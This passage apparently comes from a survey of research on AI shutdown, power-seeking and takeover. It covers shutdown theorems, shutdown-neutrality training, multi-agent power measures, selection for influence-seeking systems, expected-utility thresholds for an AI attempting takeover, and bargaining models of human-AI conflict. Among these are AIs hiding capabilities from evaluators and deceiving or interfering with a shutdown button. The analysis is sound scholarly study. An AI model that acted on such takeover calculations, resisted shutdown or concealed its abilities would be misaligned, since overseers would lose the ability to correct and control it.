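- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between prospects that it likes equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
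- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the one and a lower chance of the other.

The proof starts from the agent's indifference to the attempt itself, so the values of shutdown and staying on don't depend on which action came before. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each outcome, and the agent chooses the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely. If staying on is worth 10 and shutdown 4, preventing the press is worth 9.4, leaving the button alone 7 and causing the press 4.6. If the two values are swapped, causing the press is worth 9.4. The theorem depends only on which outcome the agent prefers, not on these numbers.

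An agent might press its own shutdown button if it expected only penalties from staying on, or if its designers had set the reward for shutting down too high, as in Carey's game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that a machine never block a shutdown instruction and never cause its own shutdown without one.

Thornley concludes that every agent that meets the conditions and has the preference will interfere, which is stronger than a result about most agents. But the theorem doesn't show how often agents would have the preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it can also compare any two runs and is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4,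 it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one.

That is about 83 per cent of the pairs, but it isn't the probability that an agent will interfere with its button. An agent may face some pairs more often than others, and some of its preferences may favour the shorter run. Still, a share this large makes it hard to design a useful agent that is indifferent to shutdown.

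The theorem about the button also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering, much like Russell's model of the coffee robot. Thornley relaxes this assumption in another theorem, which connects interference with patience. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care about an extra step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. This is a problem because developers want patient agents for long tasks, although the theorem doesn't show how much an agent would have to give up to interfere in practice.

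Developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, so that it no longer meets the condition about attempts. Thornley doubts we could rely on this. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead people or build a decoy button. Even a general aversion to interfering might be too weak if the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

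### When someone asks it to stop

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

One reason is that a request to shut down is evidence of danger. Suppose an agent thinks shutdown is worth 0 and staying on is worth 10, except for a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −500. The expected value of staying on is 4.9, so the agent prefers it. If people ask for shutdown in 90 per cent of the cases that are heading for disaster and in 5 per cent of the others, a request raises the probability of disaster to about 15 per cent and lowers the expected value of staying on to about −68. The agent can meet all six of Thornley's conditions, and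 his theorem then implies that it tries to bring about the shutdown once it receives the request.

An agent that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it complies with a request or defies it, even if everything else turns out the same. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because it requires the agent to be indifferent to its own attempts at interference.

A defender of Thornley can answer that both replies assume the agent has some concern for people. The disaster in the example has to be bad by the agent's own standards. A robot that values only coffee would take a shutdown request as a sign that somebody is about to switch it off, which gives it more reason to interfere. Carey's faulty machine would misread the request, and a machine as confident as Rob might ignore it.

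Thorstad allows for this answer, but he wants defenders to state and support the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He thinks this assumption is much stronger than the claim that agents won't always do what we want, and gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

The defender might also object to the timing. Thorstad's agent hears the request before it decides what to do about the button, but a capable agent could foresee the request and hide whatever would prompt it. An agent that used requests as warnings would usually have no reason to do this, since it would lose useful evidence. The objection is therefore strongest against agents that lack the concern for people that Thorstad describes, since an agent that didn't care about the warnings might well hide what would prompt them.

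Thorstad seems right that a preference for staying on, other things being equal, doesn't determine what an agent will do when someone asks it to stop. The dispute depends on how much weight trained agents give to what people want, and neither argument includes an estimate of that weight. Shutdown tests on language models provide more direct evidence of it.

### No preference about how long to run

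Thornley has also proposed a solution that doesn't require the agent to care about people's wishes, which is to give it preferences only between runs of the same length. The count of 36 pairs holds only if the agent can compare every short run with every long one, and this agent has no preference in any of those pairs. Its preferences have gaps there, as in the choice between Rome and Lisbon, so adding one more fact to the long run doesn't make the agent prefer either run or give it a reason to interfere with the button.

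Cullen and colleagues train agents to behave this way with a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length" histories. The agent gets less reward for a run of a given length if it has already chosen that length often. It therefore does best by varying the length and performing well at each length.

The two measures on which these agents came close to the best possible score, as Thorstad describes them, are neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

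Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

L is the length of the run, and the sum covers every possible length l. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses the same one 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a run of the same length. It averages this ratio over the lengths:

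Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / M(l)

C is the number of coins the agent collects, and M(l) is the expected number under the best policy for length l.

The dispute over lost performance comes from how this measure treats length. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long run. It averages two coins if it always makes the run long and 1.5 if it chooses the length at random, yet both policies score a perfect 1 for usefulness. If the long run offers 100 coins instead, the averages are 100 and 50.5, but the scores are still equal.

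Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax-dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent treats the length of the run as fixed, although it could change it. Thorstad points out that the number of coins the agent gives up has no upper limit. As a share of the total, the loss stays below half when there are two equally likely lengths. With ten equally likely lengths and coins available at only one of them, the agent would lose nine-tenths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

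Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that prolonged its run whenever it could collect more coins would be doing what the training is meant to prevent. As long as the decision remained with people, they could still choose a longer run when they thought it worthwhile. The loss is harder to accept in work where an agent has to keep itself running without asking, for example by charging its battery before a long job.

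Outside a grid, a system could affect how long it operates in many ways that are harder to recognise than stepping on a square. The proposal also addresses only the agent's interest in staying on. Whatever the length of the run, the agent tries to collect as many coins as it can, so it may still have a reason to take them from others who want them.

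## Competition for control among several agents

An agent can gain power without taking anything from the others, whereas an agent that collects a coin leaves one fewer for everyone else. In Tarsney's pizza example, the friends all defer to one another, so each has absolute power over the toppings at the same time. Because that power depends on how the others would respond, a friend can lose it without giving anything up. If one of them started to insist on pineapple, the rest could no longer be sure of getting a pizza without it.

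Power over the toppings would then be rivalrous, since one friend could get their way only if the others couldn't stop them. But this also depends on the friends sharing a single pizza, because if each orders separately, they can all get what they want even if they disagree and refuse to give way. So a machine's power comes at people's expense only if the machine and the people want different things for the same part of the world and the machine won't defer to them.

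### POWER with several players

In 2021, Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended Turner's POWER measure to games with several players, under Turner's supervision. Each player has a private goal, which game theorists call its type. Chance assigns the types at the start, from a distribution that everyone knows. The players then act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on its own type and on everybody's actions. A strategy tells a player what to do for each type it might have. The POWER of player *i* is

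POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ is the full set of strategies, and σ₋ᵢ is the same set without player *i*'s own. The function f gives player *i*'s expected reward for taking action a when its type is t and the others follow σ₋ᵢ. The player takes the best action for each type, and E averages the results over its possible types. Since the player's own strategy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, POWER measures the best it could do against the others' strategies, whether or not its own strategy achieves that.

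Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Your POWER over the project is highest when your colleagues ask what you want and then carry it out, and lowest when they sabotage whatever you attempt. It usually falls somewhere in between when they pursue their own aims.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards add up to the same total *c* whatever their types and actions. The players' POWER then adds up to at least *c*, and it equals *c* exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, note that a player's best possible reward is at least as high as the reward its actual strategy earns. Adding this up over all the players shows that total POWER is at least total expected reward, which is *c*. The two totals are equal exactly when no player could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

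In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Anna if they don't, so the rewards always add up to 0. Suppose Anna always shows heads and Ben shows heads half the time. Anna can expect 0 whatever she does, so her POWER is 0. Ben could win every round by showing tails, so his POWER is 1, and the sum of their POWER is 1. If both show heads half the time, neither can expect more than 0 from any action, so the sum is 0. This pair of strategies is the game's only equilibrium. If both always show heads, Anna wins every round and Ben could win every round by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2.

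Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and use the opportunities open to them. Ben has POWER only because Anna is predictable. When she learns to mix, he loses it and she gains none. But total POWER doesn't have to fall every time someone plays better. Suppose Anna mixes evenly while Ben always shows tails, which gives a total of 1. Anna can improve by always showing tails too, since she then wins every round. Ben could now beat her by switching to heads, so the total rises to 2. The theorem compares equilibrium with all other combinations of strategies, and players who are still learning can move away from equilibrium as well as towards it.

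In games at the other extreme, all players get the same reward. Stavrianos suspects, but doesn't prove, that every player's POWER is then at its maximum at the same time. This can't be true at every equilibrium. Suppose two robots each get 10 if both go to the library, 1 if both go to the greenhouse and nothing if they split up. If both are heading for the greenhouse, neither gains by changing course alone, and each has a POWER of only 1. Their shared goal allows both to have a POWER of 10, but only if they coordinate on the library.

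One commenter on the post found the theorem obvious, because a player who plays better in a constant-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and had been wrong. He also valued a proof that used the same measure as the single-agent theorems. A second commenter thought it odd that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought that ordinary intuitions about power were mistaken here.

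The first commenter's complaint is largely fair when it comes to forecasting. In a two-player constant-sum game, any gain for an AI system is a loss for the human, so we can't use the theorem to predict how often the two will be opposed. The definition of POWER is more useful than the theorem, because it also applies to games with room for mutual gain. In the data-centre game, where two agents can each grab spare computing power or leave it alone, an agent's POWER is 4 if the other waits and 1 if the other grabs. The two agents' POWER adds up to 8 if both wait, but at the only equilibrium both grab, and the total is 2. If a lone grabber gets 2 instead of 4, both waiting is also an equilibrium, with a total of 6. Whether competent agents leave each other with little POWER therefore depends on the payoffs.

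### A human and an AI on a grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo simulated a human and an AI whose goals are neither identical nor opposed. The two move around a grid of nine squares, which allows 81 combinations of positions. The human first learns the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best policy for its own goal in response. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed.

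In these simulations, a goal assigns each of the 81 combinations of positions a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo drew many pairs of goals, one for each side, and calculated both sides' POWER in every combination. The human's POWER measures how well its old policy works once the AI pursues its own goal.

When the two sides always had the same goal, their POWER was identical everywhere. The human did slightly better when the AI was in the centre of the grid and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped positions (0.914), because the AI made better use of the centre for both of them.

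When the goals were independent, the correlation between the two sides' POWER was about −0.5. Positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, even though neither side aimed to oppose the other. The human had the most POWER in the centre with the AI in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

Harris and Suo called this "misalignment by default" and measured how closely the human's and the AI's goals had to agree to remove it. They gave the AI the human's goal in some fraction of cases and an independent goal in the rest. The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's stayed negative until that fraction reached about a fifth.

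The two sides can share a square and cannot block each other, so they conflict only because each side's reward depends on both positions. If the human cared only about its own square, it would lose nothing wherever the AI went, and the negative correlation would disappear. The result therefore assumes that each side cares as much about what the other does as about what it does itself. That may be reasonable for a powerful AI whose actions change the world people live in, but it is a much stronger assumption than independent goals.

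Harris and Suo acknowledge several other limits. The human in their model never anticipates the AI or adapts to it, so the model describes an extreme case rather than the period in which people and AI systems are still adjusting to each other. We can learn little from it about evenly matched opponents. The figure of one-fifth depends on how they mixed the two kinds of goals, and they warn that a correlation between rewards is not a useful measure of alignment in real applications, because two goals can agree on most outcomes and still conflict over the ones an AI would choose. A reader also asked whether two agents with the same goal might still arm themselves and fight over resources if neither could be sure what the other was thinking. The model can't be used to answer this, because the AI learns with full knowledge of the human's policy.

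The correlation of −0.5 describes how the value of positions varies across one small grid, for goals drawn at random. It is not a probability of conflict, and the simulation does not represent what either side would risk by trying to push the other out of a good position.

### Obedient agents that still compete

Agents can also compete because each serves its own user well. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, studies games in which several people each hand their decisions to a machine. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers the value for each by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road.

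Suppose each car has the same goals as its passenger. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, since it gives 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both cars therefore take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would get an average of 4, and they could share the gain by taking turns on the motorway. Both passengers end up worse off than they could have been, even though neither car disobeyed anyone.

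Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that affect how well people do in such games. Individual alignment is how closely a machine's preferences match its user's, and individual capability is how well the machine satisfies its preferences given what the others do. Collective alignment is how similar the machines' preferences are to one another. Collective capability is how much of the loss from selfish play the machines avoid, by whatever means. In the car example, machines with no collective capability might get only 3 on average, while those with full collective capability get 4.

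They prove that any of the four can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so solving one problem doesn't guarantee solving another. They also prove that even when every machine is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its user, the only equilibrium can lose almost all of the possible gain. Suppose two assistants share a resource. If both hold back, each user gets 99 points, and if both grab it, each user gets 1. If only one grabs it, that assistant's user gets 100 and the other user gets 0. Whatever the other assistant does, grabbing earns an assistant's user one more point, so both grab and each user gets 1 instead of 99.

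As in the data-centre game, the agents compete although neither wants control for its own sake. Neither has gone against its user, so making each more loyal wouldn't help. Because the four measures are independent, AI systems could also cooperate very well with one another while serving their users badly. Better cooperation among AI systems is good for people only if the systems are also pursuing what people want.

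Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. The users' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Because the games were random, we can't infer from them how often real assistants will face payoffs like 99 and 1.

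### Selection for influence

So far the agents' goals have been fixed and only their choices have varied, but competition can also change which agents exist. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between countries will favour AI systems that gain influence, whatever their designers intend.

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or biological reproduction. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because developers build many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and the more successful systems attract more users and imitators.

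He then gives reasons why influence would help a system spread. A system built so deeply into a company's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. A system that acquires resources can do more for its owner, so more people adopt it. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and it does better whenever one of the extra options is useful. Tarsney calls this kind of advantage inclusion, here applied to what an agent's rules permit. Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, as a cuckoo's does, whether or not they intend it. Even if some developers build considerate systems, less considerate ones can displace them.

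Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks argues in words where evolutionary biology and economics would supply plenty of models. Hendrycks does cite the Price equation, but that equation describes how any trait changes and leaves open which traits have an advantage. The simplest standard model of selection between competing variants is the replicator equation. In a version that proceeds in rounds, it is

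x′ = x · f / F

where x is a variant's share of the population, x′ is its share in the next round, f is the rate at which the variant multiplies and F is the average rate for the whole population. A variant's share grows whenever it multiplies faster than average.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI agents in use seek influence, and that these agents multiply 10 per cent faster per round than the rest. The ratio of influence-seeking agents to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. It reaches 1 to 1 after *n* rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 99, so *n* is about 48. The growth is easy to miss at first, because influence-seeking agents make up only 9 per cent of the population after 24 rounds, but they make up about 99 per cent after 96.

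How long this takes depends on the length of a round. If a round is an annual product release, the variant takes 48 years to reach half the population, and developers have many chances to notice and respond. If agents copy or modify one another every day, it takes less than seven weeks. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, which is partly why he thinks people would lose control of the process.

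The variant's advantage may also depend on how common it is. Suppose agents meet at random in pairs and play the data-centre game, and those with higher payoffs multiply faster. Grabbing earns 1 more than waiting against any opponent, so grabbers take over from any starting share, and the average payoff falls from 3 when almost all agents wait to 1 when all grab. Hendrycks also points out that selection can make every agent worse off. But if grabbing against an agent that waits earns 2 instead of 4, grabbers do better only when they make up more than half the population, so a few grabbers among many agents that wait would die out.

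The equation therefore predicts how common a variant will become given an assumed advantage, but it can't show that influence-seeking has one. Whether it does depends on who or what determines which systems multiply.

### Who chooses what gets copied

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is likely to be killed or kept from breeding. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when people choose which animals reproduce, the result depends on which traits they want.

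In their view, AI systems have so far been domesticated in this sense. People have decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a competitor, so AI systems don't descend from one another in separate lines as animals mostly do. A developer who finds a dangerous trait may be able to remove it entirely from the next model instead of waiting for it to die out.

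The replicator equation shows how strong this selection would need to be. If influence-seeking agents multiply 10 per cent faster than the others, their share shrinks only if people remove more than about 9 per cent of them each round. If people remove 15 per cent each round, the share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent over the same 48 rounds. This works only if people can recognise the trait and want to remove it.

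A system could make itself hard to recognise by hiding its aims from the people who select it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to hide selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where they came from. They add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that selection spreads it. Under the replicator equation, selfishness can spread from a small initial share, which training might supply.

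When companies are competing, it is harder to tell whether people would want to remove the trait. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer in a competitive market. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can go bankrupt, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed failures in its security. They add that nuclear power also became safer. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and because engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. But they don't think this makes selection blind. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

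The comparison with flying is weakest where the buyer doesn't bear the harm. A plane crash harms the airline's customers, but a company whose AI agent takes more than its share of a common resource, or makes rivals dependent on it, may profit while others are harmed. Such a company might well choose the more grasping agent, just as each user in the game with payoffs of 99 and 1 does better with an assistant that grabs. Boudry and Friederich allow for this, noting that people have also bred dogs to fight and that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. Hendrycks adds that developers have already given up one safety property for better performance, by moving from programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that they largely can't. This shows that competition can outweigh a preference for transparency, though being hard to understand doesn't make a system selfish.

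Both sides agree that AI systems would face direct selection for survival and resources if people stopped deciding which ones to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. They think that systems copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money could be a grave danger. But they doubt that this situation would last, because highly intelligent systems would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. What those systems then became would depend on the goals they already had.

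## When taking control beats cooperating: bargaining and conflict models

Selection can spread influence-seeking systems even if none of them ever decides to take control. An agent that does consider taking control has to compare the attempt with its best alternative. If it maximises expected utility, it makes the attempt when

p·W + (1 − p)·F > C

If an agent values success more than failure, trying to take control has a higher expected value for it than not trying when p is greater than (C − F)/(W − F). Here p is the agent's chance of success, and W, F and C are the values it places on succeeding, failing and not trying.

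Suppose control of all resources is worth 1 to an agent, a failed takeover is worth 0, and people offer the agent a tenth of all resources if it cooperates. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, it attempts a takeover when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the offer is worth about 0.32, so the chance must be above about 32 per cent. Failure could also be worse than getting nothing, for instance if people would retrain the agent to work against its goal. If the linear agent values failure at −1, its threshold rises from 10 to 55 per cent.

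Tarsney's argument that near-absolute power would tempt most agents is about W. To predict an attempt, we also need the other three quantities.

### When success is easy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He considers an AI that makes and carries out plans, and that cares about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to benefit from a takeover. Whether it attempts one then depends on five things: how much it likes its best peaceful option, how much it values being in control, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing.

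Carlsmith calls the objections "inhibitions", and in the formula they reduce W. If an agent values control at 1 but counts the necessary deception and harm as a loss of 0.8, success is worth only 0.2. If a peaceful offer is worth 0.1, the agent needs a 50 per cent chance of success to make trying worthwhile. If it counts the deception and harm as a loss of more than 0.9, it won't try even when success is certain.

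The classic argument for AI takeover, which Carlsmith finds in Bostrom's work and in much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, relies heavily on the premise that some AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is nearly certain, the AI's dislike of failure hardly matters. If there are many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. An AI trained not to lie, for example, might mislead people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. And if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over, even a tiny benefit can justify it.

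A version of Bostrom's paperclip example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose an AI wants to make just one paperclip and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has done so. Taking over the world would let it keep checking until it was certain. If a failed attempt would lead people to destroy the paperclip, then C is 0.999, W is 1 and F is 0, so the AI needs a chance of success above 99.9 per cent, and even a 1 per cent risk of failure would deter it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and expected to make few under human control, would accept a much lower chance of success.

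W also depends on the kind of takeover available. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom but not want it if they could only win it by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed help from other AIs with different goals would probably have to share resources with them, which would also lower W.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that takeover is unlikely, and he would find it extremely scary if an AI could take over easily and by many routes. But weaker systems may come first, and for them the choice between takeover and cooperation is much less clear. He hopes people can use these systems' work to make later ones safer. One commenter on the essay doubted this. The commenter expected the weaker systems to see almost no value in the peaceful options, because their values would hardly overlap with ours, and to choose plans that looked harmless while improving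 their position.

In the formula, C can include the value of trying to take control later. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success today and a 60 per cent chance next year may cooperate today for that reason alone. We could then infer little from its restraint about what it would do next year.

### Robust plans and control of resources

C also depends on how well an agent can achieve its goal while people remain in charge. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of power. An agent has goal-robust power if it is well placed to achieve its particular goal whatever happens, like a traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down. It has resource control if it can allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour.

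Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to seek goal-robust power, but they don't think this has to involve seizing resources. The president of the United States controls more resources than almost anyone, but becoming president is a poor plan for someone who wants to play professional baseball. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi needs chips, but it might do better by supporting an economy that keeps producing and improving them than by seizing the factories. An AI with no physical presence might also want people around to trade with.

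But people can also make such a plan less reliable, because they might switch the AI off or use the chips for something else. Suppose the AI expects a 90 per cent chance of getting the computing power it needs if people stay in charge, a 99 per cent chance if it succeeds in taking control, and no chance if it tries and fails. It attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 91 per cent. If it expects people to replace it soon, and so expects only a 20 per cent chance of getting the computing power under human control, the threshold falls to about 20 per cent.

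Levinstein and Rushing accept that taking over could be among the best plans for an AI that saw people as a threat to its survival, or that needed large amounts of a material people also need. They recommend staying agnostic about whether an AI would seek power dangerously until we know its goal and how it could reliably achieve it. They personally estimate a 25 per cent probability that an advanced general AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They base this on their uncertainty about the AI's goals and the best means to them, not on a count of possible goals.

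### Why rational parties might fight

Even an agent with a good chance of winning a fight may prefer a deal, because even the winner suffers losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to war, so we still need to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose people and an AI are in dispute over resources worth 1. The AI would win a conflict with probability 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 to the AI and 0.5 to people, so any settlement that gives the AI a share between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves both better off than fighting.

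Fearon thinks rational states might fail to reach such a settlement for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that both problems are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities.

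Private information can lead to conflict. Suppose people don't know whether an AI is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. If fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a strong AI will accept no share below 0.7, but a weak one will accept 0.1. People think there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is strong. Offering 0.7 guarantees them 0.3, while offering 0.1 gives them 0.74 on average, so they make the low offer. One time in five the AI is strong and fights, although both sides would have preferred a settlement giving the AI between 0.7 and 0.9.

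A strong AI could try to prove its strength, but a weak one would have a reason to bluff. A strong AI that showed people how it would win might also help them stop it. Goldstein adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that people can't easily interpret what happens inside AI systems, and that the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

An AI may also have a reason to look weaker than it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised its ability. If such AIs are not too common and lose little by hiding their ability, all of them hide it, including those that share human goals. Evaluations then fail to identify the highly capable systems, and concealment is not evidence of bad intentions.

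Promises can fail even when both sides know everything. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.4 today but will soon fall to 0.1, perhaps because its developer is improving security. Fighting will then be worth 0.8 to people, so they will concede at most 0.2. The AI can get 0.3 by fighting now. People might sincerely promise it 0.35, but they will have no reason to keep the promise once the AI is weaker. If the AI expects this, it does better by fighting now.

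The speed of the change matters too. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining may break down when power shifts rapidly and by a large amount. In the example, suppose an eighth of the resources' total value becomes available before the AI weakens. People could let the AI have all of that and a fifth of the rest, for a total of 0.3, which matches what it would get by fighting. If the AI weakens sooner, people can't give it that much in time. Giving it resources in advance is also risky, since it might use them to improve its chance of winning.

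People face the same problem if the AI is becoming stronger. If its chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.9, people can get a payoff of 0.5 by fighting now but at most 0.2 by waiting. Mohseni studies a less violent version, in which people halt development because they expect a worse deal later. A reliable promise from the AI might leave both sides better off, but someone would have to enforce it against an AI that might later be able to outthink them.

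Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which people use to examine a model's internal workings, as one way to make an AI's commitments verifiable. But these tools wouldn't help an AI verify that people will keep their own commitments.

### Rights as a way out of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make cooperation more attractive. They focus on AI systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would run real risks in a conflict. A company has a motive to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. The law now treats AI systems as property, so the company also has the right to do this, and the state would support it. The system therefore has a reason to stop the company from switching it off or retraining it.

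In the model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutdown, retraining or total control. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides would try to disempower the other permanently, since anything less would invite retaliation. The payoffs below give the AI's result first:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
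| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

As in the data-centre game, each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so the only equilibrium is for both to attack, even though both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein choose the numbers to reflect four assumptions: a successful attack brings valuable resources, attacks destroy some value, attacking is better than being attacked, and mutual attacks destroy more than one-sided ones. Peace can still be an equilibrium under these assumptions, because they allow a lone attacker to get less than the 3,000 it would get from peace. Suppose sole control is worth 6,000 to the AI and failure is worth nothing. A lone attack is then worth 5,000, as in the matrix, if it has about an 83 per cent chance of success, but it is worth less than peace if the chance is below 50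 per cent. The matrix therefore describes an AI whose chance of success is already above its takeover threshold.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but they choose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest to escape. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or try to stop it first. Conflict is the only equilibrium if the AI's incentive to confront them is zero or positive.

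One possible reform would give AI systems a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's model, when people exploit an AI and it obeys, the AI would then get 1,500 and people would get 3,500. The AI would prefer obeying to attacking, which gets it 1,000, and people would prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which gets them 3,000. But if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and that leaves people with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that costs them money.

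Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages are different, because both sides can gain from trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a small agreement like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because they might not survive the overthrow. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trade can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking while the other side didn't.

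Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before because of the delay, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total. But Salib and Goldstein expect AI contract rights to allow many billions of agreements, so trades could follow one another very quickly and the discount between them might be tiny.

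Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. If all future trade is worth 5,001, cooperating is better only if the other side is at least 99.9 per cent likely to cooperate. The threshold is 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000, and about 2 per cent if it is worth 50,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems rights would help build this confidence by signalling that people intend to trade.

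A serious objection is that rights would let AI systems build up the resources they need for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict is practically certain in their model, so rights can delay it but can't make it more likely. They accept that a delayed conflict could be worse if the AI had become much stronger. Their reply also depends on the payoffs that make mutual attack the default. If peace were already an equilibrium, extra resources could cause a conflict by raising an AI's chance of success above its threshold for attacking.

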